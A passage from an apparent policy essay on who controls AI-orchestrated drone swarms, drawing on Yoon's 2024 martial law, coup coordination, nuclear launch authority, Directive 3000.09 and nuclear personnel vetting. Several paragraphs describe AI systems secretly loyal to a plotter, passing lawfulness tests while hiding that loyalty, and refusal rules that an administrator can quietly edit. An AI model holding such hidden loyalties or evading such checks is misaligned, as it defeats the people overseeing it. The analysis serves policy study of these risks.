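The troops' foot-dragging was one of several causes. Lawmakers voted about two and a half hours after Yoon's broadcast. Some had climbed fences to get in, and their staff had barricaded the doors against soldiers. If any of these people had acted differently, the vote might have come too late, but nobody can show what a fully willing force would have achieved. Yoon questioned in court whether troops could realistically have carried out an order to remove the lawmakers.

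The minister and the police chiefs went along, while colonels, battalion officers and their soldiers held back. This is troubling for anyone designing a command interface, because an orchestrator connects the top of the chain of command to the vehicles, and most of the people it makes unnecessary are in the middle and at the bottom.

Human forces can also be thoroughly obedient. In early January 2025, after the Assembly suspended Yoon, his security service blocked dozens of investigators who came to detain him. An appeals court said he had used security officials "like a private army", according to KIOS's *South Korean court sentences ex-President Yoon to 7 years in prison* (2026). Yet most of them offered no resistance when investigators returned later that month, even though their whole job was to protect him.

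### Why one refusal can spread

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is mainly a problem of coordination among officers. Davidson explains the idea in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI. Few officers want to fight their own army, so most want to be on the winning side, and each tries to guess what the others will do. Before a coup, they all expect one another to defend the government. The plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

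Coup plotters seize radio stations to announce that the generals support them. They may also call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence for consent. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can prevail in this way even if most of the rest prefer the government, because finding out what their colleagues think is dangerous.

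Singh applies his account to Moscow in 1991, where the plotters let evidence of their weakness build up in public. State television showed Yeltsin's defiance on the evening news, and viewers saw the hands of the plotters' acting president tremble at a press conference. In Seoul, lawmakers filmed themselves entering the Assembly and television carried the vote live, so every officer could see that the decree was failing.

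The chance that someone stops an order depends heavily on whether people decide for themselves, as some invented figures show. Suppose that an order needs 100 people, that a single refusal stops it, and that each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing. All 100 will obey only 0.6% of the time. If the order needs two people, both will obey about 90% of the time. But if 99 of the 100 copy whoever moves first, the group is no more likely to stop the order than one person, and the order succeeds 95% of the time. According to Singh, real officers are somewhere in between, because they watch one another before they commit.

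That makes the historical check on rulers less noble and less dependable than Forethought describes. An officer who waits to see who is winning will also serve a successful tyrant. Still, the wait gives opponents time to organise, whereas a swarm would carry out its orders without delay.

A swarm might also be a less persuasive sign of support. When a battalion takes the radio station, other officers learn that several hundred people were willing to join the coup, whereas a swarm surrounding it tells them only that somebody gave an order. Officers who understand this may hold out longer than they would against human troops. Others may assume that a large force must have many people behind it and give in sooner.

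### What a swarm still needs from people

Today's drone swarms depend heavily on human crews. If the people changing batteries at Fort Campbell had stopped work, the drones would have been on the ground within half an hour. For now, this dependence is a good reason to doubt that two people at a command interface could seize a capital by themselves.

Forethought expects robots to take over such work eventually. A more immediate problem is that crews may not know what they are helping with. Unlike a soldier at the doors of a parliament, a technician changing batteries in a car park some distance away cannot see the lawmakers. In a possible example from South Korea, Yoon is appealing a 30-year sentence on the charge that he ordered drone flights in 2024 to raise tensions with North Korea and create grounds for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the North's trash-carrying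 balloons, the Los Angeles Times reports. If the charge is true, the people who launched those drones could have done their jobs properly without knowing about the plan. Requiring commanders to tell launch crews the purpose of each mission would make the crews a better safeguard, though it would reduce secrecy somewhat.

Network engineers and supply depot staff can also stop a swarm, but many of them work too slowly to affect a crisis as short as the martial law in Seoul, which lasted about six hours. They could end an occupation that lasted a week.

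Drones also hold little ground, and they cannot search a ministry, guard prisoners or run a city. But a coup may need less than that at first. To prevent the vote in Seoul, Yoon's forces had to keep half of 300 lawmakers out of one room for a night, and armed drones above the entrances might have frightened enough of them away. However, an armed drone can do little except threaten to fire, whereas soldiers can push people back or quietly let them through. If a drone had fired on lawmakers during a live broadcast, officers elsewhere might well have turned against the president.

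Other forces are also a serious obstacle as long as people make up most of an army. They have jammers and guns and could defeat one swarm if they chose to, but they would have to choose quickly, without knowing what their colleagues intended. In Dahomey, sixty soldiers won because the rest of the army stayed out of it.

### Whether soldiers are a good safeguard

The argument can make soldiers sound better than they are, since they also rob, panic, take revenge and overthrow governments. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which relied on people. A machine that obeyed only the elected government would not have joined a coup against it.

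Whether obedient machines would make a country safer depends on whether its officers or its government pose the greater threat. The machines would protect the government from its officers, but officers could no longer protect everyone else from the government. Davidson thinks mature democracies now have less to fear from generals than from leaders who gradually dismantle the limits on their power, as he says happened in Hungary and Venezuela. If he is right, such countries would lose more than they gained. A country with a long history of military coups might reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

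An army can also investigate 20 operators much more closely than 20,000, which should help it find a thief or a lone extremist. This vetting does little good if the person choosing the operators is planning a coup, because a leader can screen for loyalty just as carefully. Suppose that 1% of 5,000 soldiers would fire on their own parliament if told to. Those 50 people would be too few to form a battalion, but more than enough to fill 20 seats at command interfaces.

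### Machines that can refuse

Designers might try to build refusal into machines that replace people who could refuse orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to, and calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". The law would place duties directly on AI agents, without having to treat them as people with rights. The paper considers this especially important in governments, where AI agents could replace officials whose refusal protects the public. Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law and decline to take part in military coups.

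To judge an order to clear the National Assembly, a machine would need to identify the building and the people inside, establish whether a decree existed and whether the president had issued it properly, decide whether there was a real emergency, and work out what the decree allowed soldiers to do to lawmakers. A swarm might have seconds to decide questions of this kind, for which the Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and took 111 days, according to Hong.

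The operator would also control much of the information that reached the machine. Yoon maintains that he sent the troops to keep order, and an operator could describe the same deployment as protecting the Assembly from intruders. The courts found that Yoon later falsified the official proclamation to hide the lack of a proper cabinet meeting, but a better-prepared ruler could have convincing documents ready in advance. Because an orchestrator divides an order into small tasks, each vehicle might receive an instruction as harmless as "hover above this gate". Any refusal would have to happen in the orchestrator, before it split up the order.

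Narrow rules would be easier to apply. The court that sentenced Yoon held that the constitution and the Martial Law Act do not let a president use martial law to infringe on the Assembly's authority, whatever his reasons. A machine with a rule against obstructing the legislature would not have to determine whether the country faced an emergency. But the same rule could prevent it from sealing the doors if armed attackers entered the building and lawmakers needed its help.

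Someone would still have to write such rules and keep them up to date. A leader who controls the defence ministry can have the ministry's rules changed, while leaving the rules to the supplier lets a company decide when an army may act. Courts have the best claim to interpret the law, but they usually rule afterwards and do not always agree. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that in one of Yoon's cases, a lower court held that presidential aides were not exempt from carrying out an instruction based on false information, but the appeal court held that officials need not follow unlawful instructions. A designer programming a machine between those two rulings would have had to guess how the appeal court would rule.

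Forethought also warns that machines trained on the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. A leader could use powerful AI to search for such loopholes systematically. A system might also pass every test of lawfulness and still be secretly loyal to somebody else.

Refusal could sometimes help the plotters. Davidson describes a military in which 10% of the AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The 10% would be enough, because nothing would oppose them. A machine that merely stops when the law is unclear would not do what Major Evdokimov did when he moved his tanks to defend the parliament, though few people would want a machine to decide for itself which side to fight on.

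Commanders have further reasons to object. An enemy who learned what made a swarm refuse could imitate it, perhaps by parking ambulances beside its guns. A swarm that stopped mid-attack could expose soldiers who were relying on it. A court martial can try a soldier who wrongly refuses an order, but it cannot try a machine. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to trust AI with difficult legal judgments, and notes that a power-seeking leader can more easily remove rules that are overcautious.

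Armed forces accept that soldiers may refuse orders. They know from long experience when soldiers do so, and an officer can argue with them. Commanders might tolerate a swarm that refuses orders if it refused only acts that rarely have a military purpose, such as armed operations around their own country's parliament, courts and broadcasters. But the swarm would need a map to identify these places, and an administrator who can edit the map could remove the parliament from it.

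## Who may lawfully give the orders

Before soldiers or machines can refuse unlawful orders, someone has to decide who may give lawful ones. In a democracy, that authority starts with elected leaders, who delegate it down through the ranks to an operator, with each delegation narrower than the last. The rules for delegating it developed in armies where a person at the bottom of the chain of command read the order and worked out how to apply it.

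### How authority reaches an operator

The US Constitution lets Congress declare war and makes the president commander in chief. By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, who each direct US forces in one part of the world or for one function, such as nuclear deterrence. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, gives advice and relays orders but commands no forces. Combatant commanders pass parts of their authority to the officers below them, who do the same, down to a captain who gives orders through a headset.

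President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". By that definition, an orchestrator is equipment, not a link in the chain, however many choices it makes in turning the captain's order into instructions for the vehicles.

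A delegation has to settle what the recipient may target, where, for how long and with how much force, and when the recipient must refer back to someone more senior. For the search of the district, it might look like this:

| Term | What a captain might receive | What the orchestrator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Vehicles leaving the district, except ambulances | A way to recognise an ambulance, and a rule for doubtful cases |
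| Area | The district as far as the ring road | A line on a map, and whether the ring road itself is inside it |
| Duration | Until 6 a.m. | An expiry time that vehicles obey even without a radio link |
| Permitted force | Block the road, and fire only in self-defence | A meaning for "self-defence" when nobody is aboard |
| Referring back | Call headquarters if a crowd gathers | The number of people that makes a crowd, and something safe to do while waiting |

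The captain can work from a loosely worded order because the captain and headquarters share the same training. The orchestrator needs a precise version written in advance, and whoever writes it exercises part of the captain's authority.

Deciding when the software must refer a case back to the operator is the hardest part of delegating authority to it. Suppose each of 100 vehicles meets one doubtful case an hour. The operator then receives one every 36 seconds on average, and handling them at 15 seconds each takes 25 minutes of the hour. A designer who thinks that is too many will let the software decide more cases itself, and it may then be using authority that nobody meant to give it.

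In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for him to decide. The commanders had to judge for themselves whether there was time for him to decide. If a swarm lost its radio link, its software would similarly have to determine whether its own permission applied.

### One person's authority over nuclear weapons

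The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons is the extreme case of power that no subordinate can veto. It began as a limit on generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred the military from dropping another atomic bomb without his express permission, and later presidents kept the decision for themselves.

A president who wants to launch nuclear weapons proves his identity to the Pentagon's command centre with a code from a card. Officers there send a coded order to the launch crews, who check it against their own codes. These checks can establish that the order is genuine, but not that the president is sober, well informed or acting within the law.

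In 1973, Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base to launch nuclear missiles. The Air Force screened launch officers closely for mental stability, and Hering asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. They took him off the course, and the Air Force maintained that a launch officer had no need to know. Hering replied that he needed to know because he was a human being, and said he would carry out any lawful order. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and his career of more than twenty years ended.

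The Air Force made a serious argument that if every crew had to satisfy itself about the president's state of mind, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched, and junior officers would be able to veto an elected leader's orders. But nobody more senior was responsible for checking the president's state of mind either, so the question went unanswered.

Officials have sometimes improvised checks on presidential orders. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. In January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly reminded officers in the command centre to involve him in any launch procedure. Neither man had a legal veto, and Milley was not in the chain of command. General Kehler told the 2017 Senate hearing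 that he would have responded to a launch order he thought illegal by saying he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know. Another witness, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon, pointed out that the president could replace a commander who resisted.

Supporters of sole presidential authority over nuclear weapons argue that a warning of incoming missiles leaves only minutes to decide, and that voters should know who is responsible. Reformers mostly accept sole authority for retaliation but want to change the rules for striking first. Since 2016, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a ban on first use unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized a nuclear strike. Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would instead have the defense secretary certify that the order is genuine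 and the attorney general certify that it is legal. That would be quicker than getting approval from Congress, but the president chooses both officials and can dismiss them. Some lawyers also doubt that Congress can limit a commander in chief this way.

Peter Feaver told the same hearing that it matters whether the military is waking the president or the president is waking the military. The argument from speed applies when the military has detected an attack. It is much weaker when a president decides to start a war, because there is time to get someone else's agreement. Most swarm operations would resemble the second case.

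Recent rules on AI and nuclear weapons keep a person in the decision but do not limit that person's power. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. The wording of all three measures would allow a president to act alone on a list of targets compiled by software.

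### Refusing orders and answering for them

On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, an Israeli brigade commander imposed a curfew from 5 p.m. on Arab villages near the Jordanian border. A battalion commander told his officers to shoot anyone found outdoors after that. Many villagers were at work in the fields and had not heard about the curfew. At the village of Kafr Qasim, border police stopped them on their way home and killed about fifty, including women and children. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let people go home.

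A military court convicted eight of the men, but all were free by 1960. Judge Benjamin Halevy held that soldiers must refuse an order when its illegality is as plain as a black flag flying above it. American military law has a similar test. A soldier may presume that an order is lawful, and can be punished for wrongly refusing one, but obedience is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was illegal.

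The test is deliberately narrow and depends on what the soldier can see. The police at Kafr Qasim were looking at farm workers on bicycles and women in a lorry. An operator who types "enforce the curfew" in a distant room sees only a lawful-sounding order. It becomes plainly criminal at the roadside, where no person is left to notice. The operator still has a legal duty to refuse, but much less chance to act on it. An orchestrator would also have applied one interpretation to every village. Nobody would have died if it had chosen the humane interpretation, but the literal one would have removed the restraint that neighbouring platoons showed.

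Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had committed atrocities in the Philippines, without proof that he had ordered the crimes. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court sets a clearer standard. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts that commanders can be liable on this basis.

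This doctrine fits a swarm poorly because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine can't commit one. If the swarm fires on an ambulance that nobody meant to hit, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The same difficulty arises with human crews. In 2015 an American gunship crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined sixteen people but prosecuted none. Orchestrators would probably make such cases more common, since they put more steps between what a person intends and what a weapon hits.

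Some liability remains. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine fired the weapon. A commander who sends the swarm out again after learning about the first ambulance is in a much worse legal position than before.

That last safeguard needs records, because a commander can more easily claim ignorance when nobody is collecting reports. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether anyone could audit an AI system's decisions afterwards (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times, 2026). In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that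 a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

The opposite danger is that the law blames someone who had no real control. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." An operator who approves three hundred proposals in a night has formally made three hundred decisions. It would be fairer to judge the operator by what the display showed and the time allowed, and to put more of the responsibility on the commander who chose to use the system with those settings.

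### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, the directive's first fixed schedule for revision, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. The update was due by 3 September, but two weeks later Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the rule, so that version appears to remain in force.

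Its central requirement, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers must leave the people who command and operate a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. It has more specific rules about what surrounds that judgment:

- **Limits in time and space.** A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
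- **Interfaces.** Trained operators must be able to understand them readily, see the system's status, tell which actions are theirs and which belong to the machine, and switch functions on and off.
- **Training.** The military services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and can use it with appropriate care under the law of war.
- **Senior review.** Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

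Whether a swarm needs the senior review depends on how its operator chooses targets. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a selection, and "any vehicle leaving the district" surely is too, so a swarm that could fire on that instruction would probably need review. If the software instead showed the operator each van to approve with a tap, the same swarm could count as semi-autonomous and skip the review, even if the operator approved every van without looking.

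The directive does not cover unarmed swarms that only watch the roads, or any system that isn't a weapon system. An orchestrator sold separately from the vehicles could therefore fall outside it too. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* asks only for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. The CSIS proposal would do more to bring command interfaces under review.

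The directive sets few limits on who may operate these weapons. It defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". It requires training, but no particular rank, length of service or standard of reliability, and it does not limit how much force one person may direct. New algorithms, missions or targets can trigger another senior review, but a change of operator does not. Officials could therefore approve a system on the understanding that majors would use it, and a unit could later give it to newly trained corporals. Other regulations cover clearances and appointments, but they were not written for situations in which a corporal controls a hundred armed vehicles.

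The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported at the time. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The department has not published the document. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be accurate, because the official was describing the present force and the doctrine is about a future one.

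Trump's June memorandum makes commanders accountable, but its accountability clause covers free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties and does not mention wrongful strikes. In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command, not with outside regulators. The Pentagon must therefore check itself, and it has been short of staff to do so. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. By February 2026, the office that helps teach those tenets had filled only three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible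 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The Senate committee's draft would make the directive's review a legal requirement. It would also require a means of stopping the system, records of how it selected targets, and a central database of failures and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. These records would make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance. The draft is not yet law. The House has passed its own bill, but the Senate has not taken up the committee's, and both expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

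### China's commanders and commissars

China's People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party and divides command within each unit. At regiment level and above, every military commander has a political commissar of equal standing. Both sit on the unit's party committee, which makes the major decisions. The commander runs operations, and the commissar looks after personnel, morale and political discipline. In an emergency, the commander can act first and report to the committee afterwards.

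The practice of having commissars countersign officers' orders comes from the Russian civil war, when the Bolsheviks needed the skills of former tsarist officers but didn't trust them. It made the army less effective, and Stalin returned the Red Army to single command in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

A commissar checks an officer's loyalty to the party, not whether an order is lawful. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He went to prison, and the army went in under another commander. Its party committee was already in place, so losing Xu did not leave it without leadership. Dividing command this way can stop an officer who turns against the party, but it gives little protection against the party's own orders.

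It also leaves the problem of who supervises the commissars. Admiral Miao Hua ran the department in charge of political work across the armed forces until the party suspended him in 2024. The party expelled him the following year.

A government could easily copy this system by seating an official it trusts beside each operator of a command interface. This would look like a safeguard from outside, but it might protect only the government, depending on who appointed the officials and who could dismiss them.

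### Elected leaders, officers or both

Elected leaders have the best claim to decide when a country uses force, because voters can remove them. They are also the people most likely to misuse a drone swarm against their own parliament, as South Korean President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in 2024 suggests. Professional officers know the weapons and the law of war, and some of them slowed Yoon's unlawful operation. But giving officers a recognised right to overrule the government would also be dangerous. General Milley's intervention during Trump's first presidency looks reassuring mainly to people who shared his opinion of Trump.

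Dividing the power between institutions avoids relying on either group's good character. In Germany, a 2005 law requires the government to get parliament's consent before sending soldiers into armed operations abroad. The government's request must state the mission, area, duration and maximum number of soldiers, and parliament can later withdraw its consent. In an emergency, the government may act first and seek consent afterwards. This delegation is much like the captain's, but it applies to a whole government.

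Limiting such a force to 500 troops would do little to limit its power if each soldier can direct a hundred armed vehicles, so its mandate would also need to limit vehicles and munitions. American law has a similar flaw. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president about 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not approved. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger, and in 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on boats in the Caribbean. Under that interpretation, a president could fight indefinitely with uncrewed vehicles without congressional approval.

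Divided power therefore works best for setting the outer limits on the use of force, because there is usually time to deliberate about them. A legislature could not practically approve each order, but it can set the targets, area, duration and size of the force. The elected government can decide whether to use that force, and officers can choose the individual orders.

Using these forces at home needs a stricter rule, because the leader asking for permission may be the threat. The second institution that must approve their use should be one the leader can neither appoint nor dismiss, such as a legislature or a court. The United States has no such rule. The Insurrection Act allows a president to send troops into American cities largely on his own judgment that the law can't otherwise be enforced, and it doesn't require those troops to be human.

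## Selecting operators and checking on them afterwards

A law can specify which office may send a swarm into a city, but someone still has to choose the person who operates the command interface. Vetting means checking that person's reliability before and during the appointment. The best documented example is the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the US military's system for certifying and monitoring people who handle nuclear weapons.

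### Skill, reliability and loyalty

Those who select operators may be looking for skill, reliability or loyalty, and a candidate can have any one of these without the others. Skill means using the interface well, even when the network fails. Reliability means turning up sober, telling the truth and following procedure. Loyalty concerns whose side the operator would take in a conflict. A skilled operator may drink too much, and a reliable one may be loyal to a general who is planning a coup.

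Skill is the easiest quality to test, because a force can put candidates in a simulator. At Fort Campbell, launching the swarm was simple but regaining control of it was hard, so a useful test would focus on regaining control. An instructor could make the software misread "stop any vehicle" and see how long the candidate takes to notice.

Loyalty is hard even to define. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) requires allegiance to the United States. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath doesn't mention the president. From August 1934, German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. These loyalties usually lead to the same conduct. An officer loyal to the constitution and one loyal to the leader would both carry out a routine order to search a district, but they might act differently if the leader ordered them to surround the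 parliament with a drone swarm. A background investigation can establish that a captain has no debts and no foreign handler, but this provides very little evidence of whether the captain would obey that order.

An interviewer could describe the search of the district and change the order step by step until it becomes unlawful, noting when the candidate objects. Candidates would soon learn the expected answers, so the exercise is probably more useful as training than as a test.

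### Rulers who choose officers for personal loyalty

Many rulers have picked officers for their personal loyalty. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for this and other measures meant to keep an army from overthrowing its ruler. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria describes the usual methods. The ruler gives sensitive commands to relatives and members of his own tribe or sect, builds a second army to balance the regular one, and has several security agencies watch both armies and one another.

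These methods often keep the ruler in power. The Assad family ruled Syria for 54 years, and an American invasion, not a coup, removed Saddam Hussein. When Syrians rose up in 2011, many Sunni conscripts deserted, but units led by Alawites, the Assads' own minority, mostly kept fighting for the government.

Armies that choose officers for loyalty have usually performed poorly in war. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, restricted realistic training and kept decisions in Baghdad, which hurt Iraq badly in its war with Iran. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let some units train properly and gave their commanders more freedom. Iraqi forces retook the peninsula in less than two days in April 1988. Kristen Harkness found that African leaders who tried to rebuild an army around their own ethnic group sometimes provoked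 coups by the officers who stood to lose their careers.

Selecting for loyalty also affects who comes forward. Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied the careers of 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. Those whose careers had stalled were more likely to join the secret police, which offered them another way up. A ruler who wants operators willing to turn a swarm on demonstrators may therefore find them among officers with stalled careers, without needing fanatics.

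An orchestrator could let a ruler choose operators for this kind of loyalty and lose less fighting ability. A ruler who replaced able officers with his relatives used to end up with an army that fought badly. If software plans the routes and assigns the vehicles, a relative with a few hours of training may be good enough, at least against an unarmed crowd. That is an inference from research on human armies, and an operator who can't cope when things go wrong would still be a weakness against an enemy with jammers. A ruler who fears his own parliament more than any foreign army may accept that weakness.

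Nuclear forces have also used group membership as a shortcut when selecting personnel. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1991) reported that Russians held most of the sensitive nuclear posts in the Soviet Union, though they made up barely half of the population. Abrams also reported that China recruited people for some posts from villages it considered politically orthodox.

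Leaders can also be wrong about who is loyal. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how Indira Gandhi, then prime minister of India, kept Sikh bodyguards close to her after her government attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in June 1984. Officials had suggested moving the guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing people from her own house for their religion. In October two of the guards, including her favourite, killed her.

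### The Personnel Reliability Program, step by step

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in May 2022. The Department of War's official list of such manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed that version in July 2026.

Commanders start by classifying the posts. A post is "critical" if its holder can reach a weapon and knows enough to damage or launch it. People who handle launch codes or prepare targeting material also hold critical posts. A post is "controlled" if its holder has access but lacks technical knowledge, as with crane operators and many guards. Clerks and cooks need no certification. Commanders must keep the number of certified posts to the minimum, and officials review the list every year.

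An Air Force lieutenant chosen for a missile crew, which is a critical post, normally needs eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, based on an investigation that closed within the past five years. Specially trained medical staff then read the lieutenant's health records and refer anything doubtful to a designated medical authority, who must evaluate the lieutenant afresh if the records are inadequate. In 1991 Abrams listed a physician's examination of every candidate and standard psychological tests among the improvements that the military had not adopted. The procedure still relies mainly on records, with a mental health consultation if the evaluation indicates a need for one.

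A certifying official makes the decision after reading the lieutenant's personnel file and interviewing the lieutenant. The interview may not also serve as a routine welcome briefing. Drug testing is mandatory. The official must judge whether the lieutenant is dependable, alert and technically able, copes well with change and emergencies, and has emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

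The manual lists nine areas of concern: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computers. It also lists mitigating facts for each. For example, debts that follow a divorce or job loss count less against a candidate than gambling debts. A few findings disqualify a candidate automatically, such as drug trafficking or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. Otherwise the official makes "an overall common sense judgment".

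Monitoring continues after certification for as long as the lieutenant holds the job. The official must observe the lieutenant often, and the lieutenant must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Everyone in the programme agrees to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests.

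The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires military members of the programme to take a drug test every calendar year. They must also report medical and mental health treatment that may affect their reliability, including appointments held by phone or video. Reservists who go more than 75 days without nuclear duty or training come off duty until officials have checked their records and interviewed them again.

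An official with doubts about the lieutenant can suspend certification for up to three months and extend the suspension in three-month steps to a year. Suspension takes the lieutenant off nuclear duty without starting permanent removal, which is called decertification. For decertification, the certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a reviewing official then examines the case. If the reviewer agrees, the decision goes on the lieutenant's permanent record, and only the head of the service or agency concerned can approve a return.

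Much of this would suit swarm operators, but the division into critical and controlled posts would not, because it assumes that a person needs technical knowledge to do the greatest harm. A crane operator at a missile base can touch a warhead but can't launch it. An orchestrator that understands ordinary speech removes the need for that knowledge, so anyone who can reach a working headset would belong in the critical group. The force would have to either run the full checks on many more people or keep many people away from the headset.

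The demand for a positive attitude could also exclude operators who question doubtful orders. Major Hering, who asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, would probably have struggled to meet it. A force that wants operators to ask such questions should not let an official treat the questions as a bad attitude.

The certifying official must decertify an operator after a "loss of confidence" in their reliability, which requires no offence or diagnosis. Commanders need this discretion because worrying behaviour doesn't always fit a category, but one who was planning a coup could use it to replace every operator who might object. The reviewing official is a check on this, but usually belongs to the same service. If the force could be used at home, an inspector or judge outside the chain of command should also be told of any sudden run of removals.

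Commanders may also be too lenient. Abrams noted that short-staffed officers had used mentally unstable people for short-term duties. A unit with four trained swarm operators and an operation that night would face the same pressure.

### What sixteen years of removals can show

Abrams obtained the programme's annual figures for 1975 to 1990. The figures are dated, because both the arsenal and the rules have since changed, but they cover an unusually large number of people.

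| Year | People certified | People decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

He gives a total of 66,503 decertifications, although his yearly figures and his list of causes both add up to 66,133. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of them. Mental, physical or character traits that made a person unreliable accounted for 20%, courts-martial and serious convictions for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for about 11% and negligence for 8%.

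The annual rate stayed between 4% and 5% until 1983, then fell to about 3%. Abrams attributes most of the fall to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Removals for drugs dropped sharply, while removals for alcohol increased. The delay of about three years is plausible, since tests would at first catch existing users and only later discourage others.

The same removal rate can come from a good system or a bad one. It depends on how many unreliable people there are, what share of them officials find, and how many reliable people they remove by mistake:

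removal rate = (unreliable share × share found) + (reliable share × share removed by mistake)

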